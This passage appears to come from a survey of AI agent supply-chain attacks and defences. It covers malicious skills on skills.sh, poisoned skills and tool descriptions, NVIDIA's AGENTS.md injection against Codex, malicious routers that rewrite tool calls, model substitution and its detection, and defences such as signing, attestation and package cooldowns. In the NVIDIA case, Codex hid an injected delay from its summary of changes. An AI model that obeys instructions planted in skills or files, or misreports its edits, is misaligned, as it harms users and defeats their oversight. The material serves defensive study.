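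1. On 2 July the attacker registered a lookalike web address and copied Paperclip's entire source code to a GitHub account with a similar name.
2. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh. They were still identical to the genuine ones, and one already showed 2,264 installs.
3. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide that told agents to download and run a program. The program collected credentials for cloud services, code repositories and other systems and sent them to the attacker.
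4. Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of its report.

The main skill files described legitimate tasks and referred agents to the set-up guide only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started, so a user who read only the main file would have found nothing wrong. The attacker had also put malicious code into the copied Paperclip program, which the guide steered agents towards installing.

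In the same month, the attacker uploaded two ordinary packages with similar malware to PyPI. People spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. One campaign is limited evidence, but it suggests people watched skill registries much less closely than package registries.

By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls these "downloads" in its headline, though the article explains that they are not unique users. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. The number is probably far smaller than the counter suggests, for several reasons:

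- The total adds up the installs of separate skills. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Users apparently tended to install the whole set. If they continued to do so, 1.7 million installs would mean fewer than 300,000 installations of the set.
- The same person or automated system can install a skill many times.
- Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received clean instructions, although a later update could have brought in the malicious guide.
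- Even the malicious version stole nothing until an agent followed the guide or somebody installed or ran the altered program.

### Experiments with poisoned skills

Install counts also don't measure how often agents act on malicious instructions. Two studies from 2026 measured this in agents that had already loaded the skill.

Qu and colleagues hid malicious operations in the code examples and configuration templates of skills. An agent that uses such an example copies the malicious part into its own code and may then run it. The team used a language model to expand 81 handmade skills into a collection of 1,070 and tested all of them on eight combinations of agent and model.

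| Agent | Model | Ran the malicious code | Wrote or ran it | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% |
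| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% |

The percentages count technical failures as unsuccessful attacks, which makes two of the rows misleading. Excluding those failures, GPT-5.4 in Codex ran the malicious code in about 10% of trials, and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands in about 72%. For comparison, the team also openly told Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to carry out the harmful action, and this never worked.

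Claude Code has its own layers of security checks, while OpenHands relies on the model's caution. GLM-4.7 ran malicious code 11 times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.6 did so more than four times as often. Qu and colleagues conclude that such checks are critical for models with weak safety training and nearly redundant for those with strong training, such as Sonnet 4.6. "Nearly redundant" seems too strong given that model's increase. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the checks may not explain all of the difference in rates.

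A scanner that looked for known warning signs caught 90.7% of the skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model's safety training.

Liu and colleagues wrote skills that contained only routine-looking rules in plain language, with no malicious code. The agent wrote the harmful code itself while trying to follow the rules, so a scanner that searches the skill for dangerous code would find none. The team tested OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7) on 600 tasks. Average success rates ranged from 36% to 62% for leaking confidential data and from 31% to 64% for running the attacker's commands. The most vulnerable configurations reached 78% and 67%, respectively.

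Two security tools flagged none of these skills, although they detected up to 99.8% of those made with more conventional methods. After the team revised its skills to be more effective, the tools still detected at most a third of them. A reviewer that checks what the instructions would lead an agent to do might perform better, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They also found that models trained more heavily to follow instructions were easier to deceive, much as in the experiments with altered chat templates.

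The success rates are higher than most of those in the table, but the studies used different attacks and models, so the difference doesn't show that malicious skills work better without code. Neither establishes how often an agent would choose the malicious skill from the many available.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can write a tool's description so that the model prefers that tool to others the user has installed. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that an attack through the tool's code succeeds only if the user installs the tool, the model selects it, and the code does something harmful. A tool normally receives only what the model includes in the tool call, not the whole conversation. But if it runs on the user's machine, it can access the same files as the agent, including the agent's memory and stored credentials.

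The team also found that commercial language models could write working malicious tools for an average of 1 to 4 cents each. The researchers collected 1,300 of these tools, covering 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, and added the same behaviours to 5,727 real tools. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged many harmless ones. When a tool runs on the supplier's server, a scanner may have no code to read.

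A poisoned description can also work without any malicious code in the tool, by instructing the model to misuse a different tool that the user has good reason to trust. Microsoft lists this among the ways to abuse MCP and says poisoned tool descriptions have been a practical threat since 2025, though it doesn't describe a specific theft. The model might never call the poisoned tool, in which case a log of tool calls would show only the trusted one.

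### Whether this is a new kind of attack

In June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents, Microsoft's AI Red Team added seven categories to its taxonomy of agent failures. One is goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another aim. Another is agentic supply-chain compromise, in which plain-language instructions change an agent's behaviour "without touching any binary" (program file). Microsoft argues that this kind of compromise was not possible before agents began to read tool definitions from public registries.

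The malicious skills found so far fit that description only partly. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% of which used a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc. It describes the dominant pattern as "conventional malware wearing an agent delivery frame". Snyk found malicious code in all 76 of its confirmed cases, although 91% also contained instructions meant to manipulate the agent. *MalSkillBench* also found behaviour with no counterpart in ordinary malicious packages. For example, two skills gave the agent a new identity and new goals, and a script bundled with them rewrote the agent's prompt.

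OpenAI was less impressed by an attack that NVIDIA's red team demonstrated. NVIDIA put a malicious library into a small test project and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the project, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with new instructions. Codex followed them, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving the delay out of its summary of the changes. The code also contained a comment instructing other models not to mention the delay. NVIDIA demonstrated only one scenario, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

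NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency (a package that a program needs), and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. NVIDIA's own example supports it, because the library was already part of the program and could have caused the delay without Codex. However, Codex put the delay into the developer's own code, where it would remain even if somebody removed the library.

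OpenAI's argument applies only to attackers who can already run code in the project. Backslash Security describes a case where they can't, in which a developer runs Codex unsupervised on a stranger's project whose AGENTS.md contains hostile instructions. At Black Hat in August 2026, researchers from Novee showed that an attacker could start an attack with a GitHub issue. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that in OpenAI's own repository, a writable AGENTS.md could carry the attacker's instructions from one automated stage to the next. OpenAI then separated the stages and documented the file as an untrusted input.

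| Case | Could the attacker already run code? | What the instructions did |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's test | Yes | Made the agent change the program and hide the change |
| Hostile project file | No | Directed the agent from the start of the session |
| Novee's attack on OpenAI's repository | No | Directed later stages of automated work |
| ClawHavoc | No | Persuaded users to install malware |
| skills.sh campaign | No | Told agents to download and run malware |
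| Skills tested by Liu and colleagues | No | Led the agent to write the harmful code itself |

OpenAI's argument applies only to NVIDIA's test. Microsoft's claim of novelty is strongest for the skills of Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker supplies no program, and for hostile project files that work the same way. It is weakest for ClawHavoc, because a person who followed the same installation instructions on an ordinary web page would have installed the same malware.

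## 2026: Services that sit between the agent and its model

A router passes an agent's requests to model providers and returns their answers. Unlike a malicious skill, which leaves a file that somebody can inspect, a router can change what the agent does without altering any file on the user's machine. In 2026, researchers found nine routers doing this.

People use routers because one account gives access to many models, the router can switch providers when one fails, and resold access may be cheaper or work in regions where the provider restricts sales. Routers include cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, the marketplace OpenRouter, programs such as LiteLLM that companies can run themselves, and small resellers. According to *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), roughly 88% of mainstream agents (not of users or traffic) are set up to send traffic through a relay that the user has authorised.

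### How a changed answer becomes a changed action

An agent normally reaches its model over an encrypted connection, which prevents anyone along the way from reading or altering the messages. To use a router, the user replaces the provider's address in the agent's settings with the router's. The encrypted connection then ends at the router, which decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way. The router therefore holds everything in plain text, including the system prompt, the user's files and any passwords in them.

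Suppose a customer emails the small firm with the payment assistant to ask when the office opens.

1. The harness sends the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's email to the router, which forwards them unchanged.
2. The model returns a tool call to send the reply "We open at 9."
3. The router changes the 9 to a 10 and passes the tool call on.
4. The harness finds a valid request for a permitted tool and sends the email. Its log truthfully records a reply that gives the opening time as 10.

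In the formula for one step of the agent loop, the router adds a function *ρ* between the model and the harness:

*a = run( ρ( model( build( p, h, o ), w ) ) )*

An honest router leaves the answer unchanged, so *ρ(r) = r*, but a dishonest one can return anything, even though the code, prompt and weights are all intact. It can also keep the model from detecting the wrong time in the next round, because the harness sends the history back through the router, which can restore the 9 before the model receives it.

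A router therefore has about as much control over the agent's actions as someone who serves a model with altered weights, and the same checks in the harness limit both. A router can also copy passwords from the traffic, and the user has no way of noticing.

Routers often form chains. A reseller may buy access from a larger reseller that uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company that runs the model. Each of them can read and change the traffic, but the user chose only the first reseller.

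### The test of 428 routers

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, published what they call the first systematic study of these attacks. They bought access to 28 paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and in shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes the test:

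1. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent that ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment.
2. They gave the agent a random selection of tasks that normally lead to commands, package installations and file changes. They also let the routers see planted credentials, including keys for AWS accounts and for a wallet of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.
3. They ran every tool call that came back and watched the sandbox for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.
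4. A second agent reviewed the suspicious cases and sorted them into harmless changes, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package. They counted an AWS key as stolen only if somebody later used it.

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
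| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two selective routers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without human approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. A user who briefly tested either router would probably have found nothing wrong. The wallet contained less than $50, so its loss shows only that somebody was willing to steal.

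Liu and colleagues also checked whether agents would notice a changed answer. They built a malicious router and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agents (OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code). None of the agents verified that the answer came from the model unchanged. At least 99.6% of the rewritten tool calls arrived in a form the agent could run. An approval request or a sandbox might still have stopped some of them, so the share of attacks that would have succeeded may be lower.

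### Decoy routers and stolen keys

An honest router can also pass its customers' traffic to an attacker, for example by buying access from a dishonest supplier. To study this, the researchers first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

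They then set up deliberately insecure relays as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some were probably automatic scans, but other people also used the decoys in working routes for agents. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, along with 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines.

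In all 440 sessions, the researchers could have inserted a command into the agent's tool calls. In 401 of them (91%), Codex was running commands without asking for approval. The users in these sessions had not knowingly connected to a decoy, since their traffic had arrived through other people's relays. The 91% figure comes from users whose requests ended up on insecure relays, so it may not hold for Codex users in general.

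### What the sample shows about mainstream services

The 428 routers are mostly low-priced or free services. Most come from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones are built from two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues excluded business services and invitation-only ones, so the study can't support an estimate for Amazon Bedrock or OpenRouter, which have far more to lose from being caught than a reseller who can reopen under another name.

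The figures are also uncertain for the resellers themselves. Even if the 28 paid routers were a random sample, one malicious router among them would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The count of nine is a minimum, because other routers may turn malicious only under conditions that the test never met. Where routers form a chain, the seller whose router failed the test may have been honest, and the malicious router may have been further along.

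A large mainstream router can read and change the same traffic as a small one, so its customers have to rely on its reputation, contract and security. Companies that run their own router avoid relying on an outside operator, but they concentrate their keys in one place and depend on the router's own supply chain, as the LiteLLM package compromise showed. In August 2026, LiteLLM also disclosed a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a server the user chose. Fixed versions were already available.

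### The July 2026 study of coding agents

Liu and colleagues showed that altered tool calls reach agents. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do with these calls. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects.

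The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, planting bugs, stealing private data and adding malicious packages. For each agent and setting, they ran every tool call once on every task, which made 1,200 runs with one injection each. To keep other conditions the same, their router replayed recorded model answers and altered only one. It did so in four ways:

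- It replaced the answer with the malicious tool call.
- It kept the answer and added the tool call.
- It added the tool call and rewrote the model's explanation to match.
- It generated a new answer that combined the original with the attack, so that there was no visible edit.

None of the agents blocked any injected tool calls. This was almost certain with the settings that approve everything, but the six more restrictive settings failed too. Claude Code's planning mode, which is meant to be read-only, failed because the restriction is an instruction to the model and the injected call never passed through the model. Automatic reviews failed because the agents sent their review requests through the same router. Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval, so they did not measure how often an attentive user would have stopped the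 attack.

Users might not notice afterwards either. In a further test with Claude Code and four models, the injection reduced the share of completed tasks by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in a code-checking tool when an injected call downloaded and ran an unrelated script. The agent then continued fixing the bug.

Fu and colleagues also tried two checks on Claude Code. The first was an allowlist that permitted only known web domains and packages. The second was a separate model that reviewed tool calls over a direct connection to its provider, bypassing the router. The table shows the share of malicious calls that each check blocked. The last column gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless.

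| Check | Answer replaced | Call added | Explanation rewritten | Answer regenerated | Harmless share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

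Three of the four reviewers did clearly worse when the router left or wrote a plausible explanation around the malicious call.

Liu and colleagues had reported a much better result for a similar allowlist, which blocked all 1,000 attacks in their test and 1% of harmless commands. But their attacks all downloaded something from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package, which is what the list checks for. Nearly a third of the calls in the later study wrote or edited files and may not have mentioned a domain or package. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the allowlist, for example by hosting the malicious file on a permitted domain, the allowlist blocked none of the attacks.

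Both studies used invented attacks, and three tasks are too few to estimate rates precisely. But the results show that agents accept a router's answer as the model's own, and that checking the contents of a tool call catches only some of the changes.

### Silent substitution

A router's operator can also charge for an expensive model and send the request to a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services by fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic features of its answers. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The same service charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini-2.0-flash and apparently delivered the newer Gemini-2.5-flash.

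For an agent, model substitution is a security problem as well as a fraud. The user may have chosen the model because it resists prompt injection, and the replacement may be less resistant. The replacement could also have backdoored weights, although none of these studies reports such a case.

A LessWrong post, *the name is not the model*, describes a model whose safety results changed with the route requests took to reach it, although its name stayed the same. The post stresses that this doesn't show that either provider used different weights or acted deceptively. Providers may compress the weights, add a system prompt or use different randomness settings. A useful test has to distinguish these ordinary differences from the use of a different model.

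### How statistical tests compare models

A tester who has the weights of the advertised model can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the service's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each of the service's answers among many reference answers to the same prompt. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely, so clustering at certain ranks indicates a difference. The paper also considers a dishonest provider who substitutes only some answers and might recognise unusual test questions, so the test prompts resemble normal traffic.

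Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution that needs only one answer per prompt. It measures how surprising each answer is to the reference model. The surprisal *s* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high values. At each position, the model's own probabilities also determine the average surprisal *H* and its variance *σ²*. The score of a whole answer is

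*z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)*

where the sums run over all its tokens *t*. An answer from the reference model should score near zero, while one from a different model tends to contain words that the reference model finds surprising and to score higher. The test then has three steps:

1. The tester recalculates the scores for many values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and picks the value at which they add up to about zero. This removes differences that affect all answers alike, as an honest provider's settings usually do.
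2. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3.
3. The tester compares the count with a threshold. To set it, the tester runs the reference copy with 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use, and chooses a threshold that at most 5% of honest batches exceed under any of them.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest batch of 200 answers would contain an average of 0.27 answers scoring above 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8 because honest providers' settings produce more outliers than that.

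On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 3.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and 6.9% for Gemma-4-31B-it. The next table shows how often the test detected a service that advertised the Qwen model but used a substitute for 10% of 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
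| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Detection was easier for Gemma, with a rate of at least 89% for every substitute. On long answers, the test almost never detected one version of the older Qwen model, even when that version replaced a quarter of the answers. Mei and colleagues also adapted two earlier tests, including the rank-based one, to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. That comparison covers only short answers, and Mei and colleagues developed a competing test themselves.

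A test of 200 answers costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. But the tester needs the weights of the advertised model, so this method can't check a router that claims to sell GPT or Claude. An alarm also doesn't prove fraud, since the test flagged a Qwen service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues measured the detection rates on simulated substitutions, made by mixing answers from two models, rather than on services that were actually cheating.

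These tests offer little protection against a router that attacks an agent. One malicious tool call among 200 answers raises the count by at most one, far below the threshold. A backdoored copy of the advertised model would also be hard to detect, since the test is already unreliable at detecting a closely related model with no backdoor.

### Signed responses

A provider could make changes to its answers detectable by signing them, as software companies sign updates. The agent would check the signature before running a tool call and reject any answer that a router had changed.

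Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool, the details of the call, the reason the model stopped and a random number that the agent supplies with each request. The random number prevents a router from reusing an old signed answer. The signature doesn't cover the request, so a router could still change the request and deliver the provider's signed answer to the altered version. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) instead ties the signature to the request as the client sees it, and keeps the existing format of requests and answers so that providers can add it without breaking current programs.

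*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes a lighter scheme called sign-c. The model provider signs only the parts of an answer that cause actions, and a small program on the user's machine checks them. Its developers have run sign-c on a widely used relay. But the scheme can't protect users until providers sign their answers, and Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did so for tool calls.

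Signatures leave three gaps. The router can still read and steal everything in the traffic. An agent that acts on an answer as it arrives may do so before it can check a signature at the end. A valid signature shows only that the provider sent the answer, so it doesn't rule out a backdoored model.

### Routers in attested hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) described a router called AEGIS that prevents its own operator from reading or changing the traffic. AEGIS needs no help from model providers. The part of the router that handles plain text runs in an enclave, a section of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operating system. The rest, including billing and the choice of account, stays outside the enclave.

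To give the user evidence that the enclave is running the right program, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it, a procedure called attestation. A small program on the user's machine compares this fingerprint with that of the published source code and sends the request only if they match. The enclave then forwards the request unchanged to one of a fixed list of providers and returns the answer unchanged. This also prevents the operator from swapping the model's name in the request.

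In tests, all four types of attack from the April study worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. For short requests, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay program without an enclave, while the model typically took about a second to answer. Delays were longer for large requests, at 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 for 4 megabytes.

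The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, the account and provider involved, and the number of tokens. This metadata may reveal some of the content, because an observer who knows the length of each token in a streamed answer can sometimes reconstruct the text. The operator can also refuse service. Users have to trust the hardware's maker, and the design does not cover physical attacks on the enclave or attacks that infer its secrets from side effects such as timing.

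Attestation also proves only which program is running, so somebody still has to read the program to check that it is safe. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles plain text to 851 lines for this reason. When they planted ten faults in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, though a dishonest operator would probably hide faults more carefully.

Keeping AEGIS small means it can't translate between different providers' formats, which some customers want from a router. It also protects only people whose operator installs it, and a reseller who profits from stolen credentials has no reason to. Customers would have to avoid routers that don't offer attestation. Connecting directly to the provider removes the problem, but many of these customers use a router because direct access is too expensive or unavailable where they live.

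## 2025 to 2026: Defences, and which compromise each one stops

An agent still depends on the suppliers of its harness, prompt and model even if it connects directly to its model provider instead of through a router. Registries, software companies and governments responded to the attacks of 2025 and 2026 with several kinds of defence. Signatures and inventories help users trace where a component came from. Waiting periods and reviews give people time to notice tampering before anyone installs the component. Narrow permissions and isolation limit the harm if nobody notices the tampering.

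### How a signature check works

Software publishers have signed their files for decades, and some developers now sign model weights as well. A signature check works like this:

1. The publisher computes a fingerprint *H(f)* of the file *f*. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint.
2. The publisher combines the fingerprint with a secret key to make a signature *s*, and releases *f* and *s* together.
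3. The user's computer receives a file *f′* and computes *H(f′)*. Using the publisher's public key, it tests whether *s* is a valid signature for that fingerprint. The test succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the matching secret key made the signature.
4. The computer confirms that the public key belongs to the publisher the user expects.

Without step 4, the check gives almost no protection, because an attacker can sign an altered file with his own key. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, handles this step by linking each signature to an account the publisher logs in with. *Sentry* (2025), which applies Sigstore to machine learning, explains that Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a log, which the user's computer consults during the check.

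### Valid signatures on compromised components

A signature can't show that the person using the publisher's account is the publisher. Both malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework came from the genuine PyPI publisher associated with Microsoft, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. A check that accepts every release from this publisher would have passed both. The tampered SolarWinds and XZ releases also had valid signatures.

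A signature on a model covers the weights but not how the developer produced them. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will therefore sign the backdoored weights.

There is a further gap for people who run models on their own machines. They usually download a compressed copy that someone other than the developer has made, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to their file. The person who made the copy could sign it, but a dishonest one could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could instead repeat the compression and compare the results bit for bit, much as Wheeler did with compilers. In slightly simplified form, the compressed file *Q* is

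*Q = T(W, r, c, m; E)*

where *W* is the original weights, *r* the compression recipe and *c* the calibration data that shows which weights matter most. The other contents, such as the chat template, are *m*, and *E* is the computing environment, including the compiler and processor type.

Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the format has no field for *E*. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution. The information missing from the GGUF repositories is not evidence of tampering.

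The problem looks fixable. Using only the published information for four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format. After adding two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. But an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during compression, so any backdoor in the original weights will also be in the compressed file.

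### Build provenance and short-lived credentials

Build provenance is a signed statement from the build system that identifies a package's source code and how the package was built. The tampered Nx versions had no such statement, but provenance protects users only if their own software refuses packages that lack it.

A provenance statement would not have exposed the tampered release of Amazon Q. AWS's normal process built the release from the official repository, so the statement would have been accurate, and somebody would still have had to read the altered packaging script to find the tampering.

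PyPI and npm also let projects publish without a permanent token. The build system proves to the registry which project and job it is running, and the registry returns a credential that soon expires (after 15 minutes on PyPI). The attackers behind the Nx, Cline and LiteLLM releases all used stolen permanent tokens, so this would have blocked that method of attack. Projects must also delete their old tokens, the step Cline got wrong.

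An attacker who can run code inside the publishing job can request a new credential, and the cache attack on Cline would have given an attacker that ability. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder made a similar point about the agent-framework malware, telling Help Net Security that a build system able to request access "is itself a credential".

### Inventories that include prompts

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program and their versions. After an attack, a company can use it to find which of its machines have the affected version, but it doesn't block the attack. Ordinary inventories list code, but Microsoft advises companies to make an SBOM for every agent they deploy and to include plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. It also advises them to check signatures and provenance before installing plugins and MCP servers,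 and to scan registries for hidden instructions in tool descriptions.

The useful entry for a prompt is a fingerprint of the approved text. A program outside the agent can compare it with the fingerprint of the text in use and raise an alarm if they differ. The same check works for tool descriptions, which a server's operator can change at any time. The alarm shows only that the text has changed, so a person has to read the new version to judge whether it is harmful.

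### Pinned versions and internal mirrors

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a component instead of the newest. Developers usually do this with a lock file, which lists the versions and often their fingerprints. LiteLLM had pinned the components of its official ready-made image, which was not compromised, but it had not pinned the Trivy scanner in its build system.

A project whose lock file pinned agent-framework to 1.26.0 would have kept installing the clean release. IT-Administrator writes that lock files would not have protected users, but that is true only of projects that had updated their lock files to a malicious version. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) recommends pinning components to an unchangeable fingerprint of the code. An attacker with repository access can sometimes move a version label to altered code, but can't give that code the old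 fingerprint.

A company can also make its machines install only from an internal mirror, its own store of approved packages, so the choice isn't left to individual developers. But if the mirror has already copied a malicious version, it will keep supplying that version after the public registry removes it, until someone deletes the copy.

### What a waiting period would have prevented

Pinned components still need updates, and each update could be the tampered one. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. If a malicious release stays available for a time *T* and the wait is *d*, users can install it only during a period of length

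*max(0, T − d)*

A wait longer than *T* therefore gives complete protection. A shorter wait may only delay infection, because a computer that updates automatically will install the malicious release as soon as the wait ends.

The table applies this to incidents with known times. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* gives the times for agent-framework. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) gives the figure for chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages compromised in September 2025. Heffner's *patch fast let it bake* gives the time for axios, another JavaScript package.

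| Release | Time available | Stopped by a 24-hour wait? | Stopped by a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | Yes | Yes |
| axios | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Nx | 4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours, until a clean version | If withdrawn in time | If withdrawn in time |
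| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | 31.5 hours, until a clean version | No | If withdrawn in time |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 22 days | No | No |
| XZ Utils | 34 days, until disclosure | No | No |
| SolarWinds Orion | About 9 months | No | No |

It matters whether a publisher withdraws a bad release or only replaces it, because a wait delays the clean version too. With a 24-hour wait, computers would have accepted the tampered version of Amazon Q from 20:29 on 18 July and its replacement only from 03:58 on 20 July, so the exposure would have lasted just as long. A seven-day wait would have ended at 20:29 on 24 July, the day after AWS first acknowledged the problem, and would have worked if AWS had withdrawn the tampered version by then.

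Other reviews also support waiting a few days. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that the attackers had less than a week to act in eight of them. GitHub reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a short wait would have filtered out most of the malicious releases. But these samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered, most of them quickly. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system (The Hacker News, *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption*, 2026). A backdoor in a model's weights is also unlikely to be discovered within a week.

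In 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker can no longer add a malicious file to an old version that users already trust. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method, according to Clubic's *GitHub prend des mesures pour éviter que les pires cyberattaques*.

### Objections to waiting

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and discover the problem. The LiteLLM attack supports his objection, since a crash on a user's machine revealed it. If everyone had waited a week, that crash would have come a week later. But the security company Socket flagged the malicious version of axios about six minutes after publication, according to Heffner. Companies like Socket examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them, so they could continue their work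 even if everyone waited, though attackers would have more reason to write code that gets past scanners.

More seriously, a wait can also delay repairs. A company with a strict seven-day wait could have left its provider keys exposed for up to a week after the fix for LiteLLM's August 2026 flaw came out, while attackers could read about the flaw. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, therefore proposes security updates immediately and delays only the others. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that Dependabot and two other tools can also lift the wait when somebody publishes a security advisory about the version in use. This exception doesn't help if a developer fixes a flaw without announcing it.

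Waiting also causes inconvenience. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company gateway with a seven-day wait for npm and PyPI packages. The gateway refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, about six a day, and those Jurković looked at were normal releases. Many companies would probably accept that rate, but the refusals are no evidence that the gateway stopped an attack.

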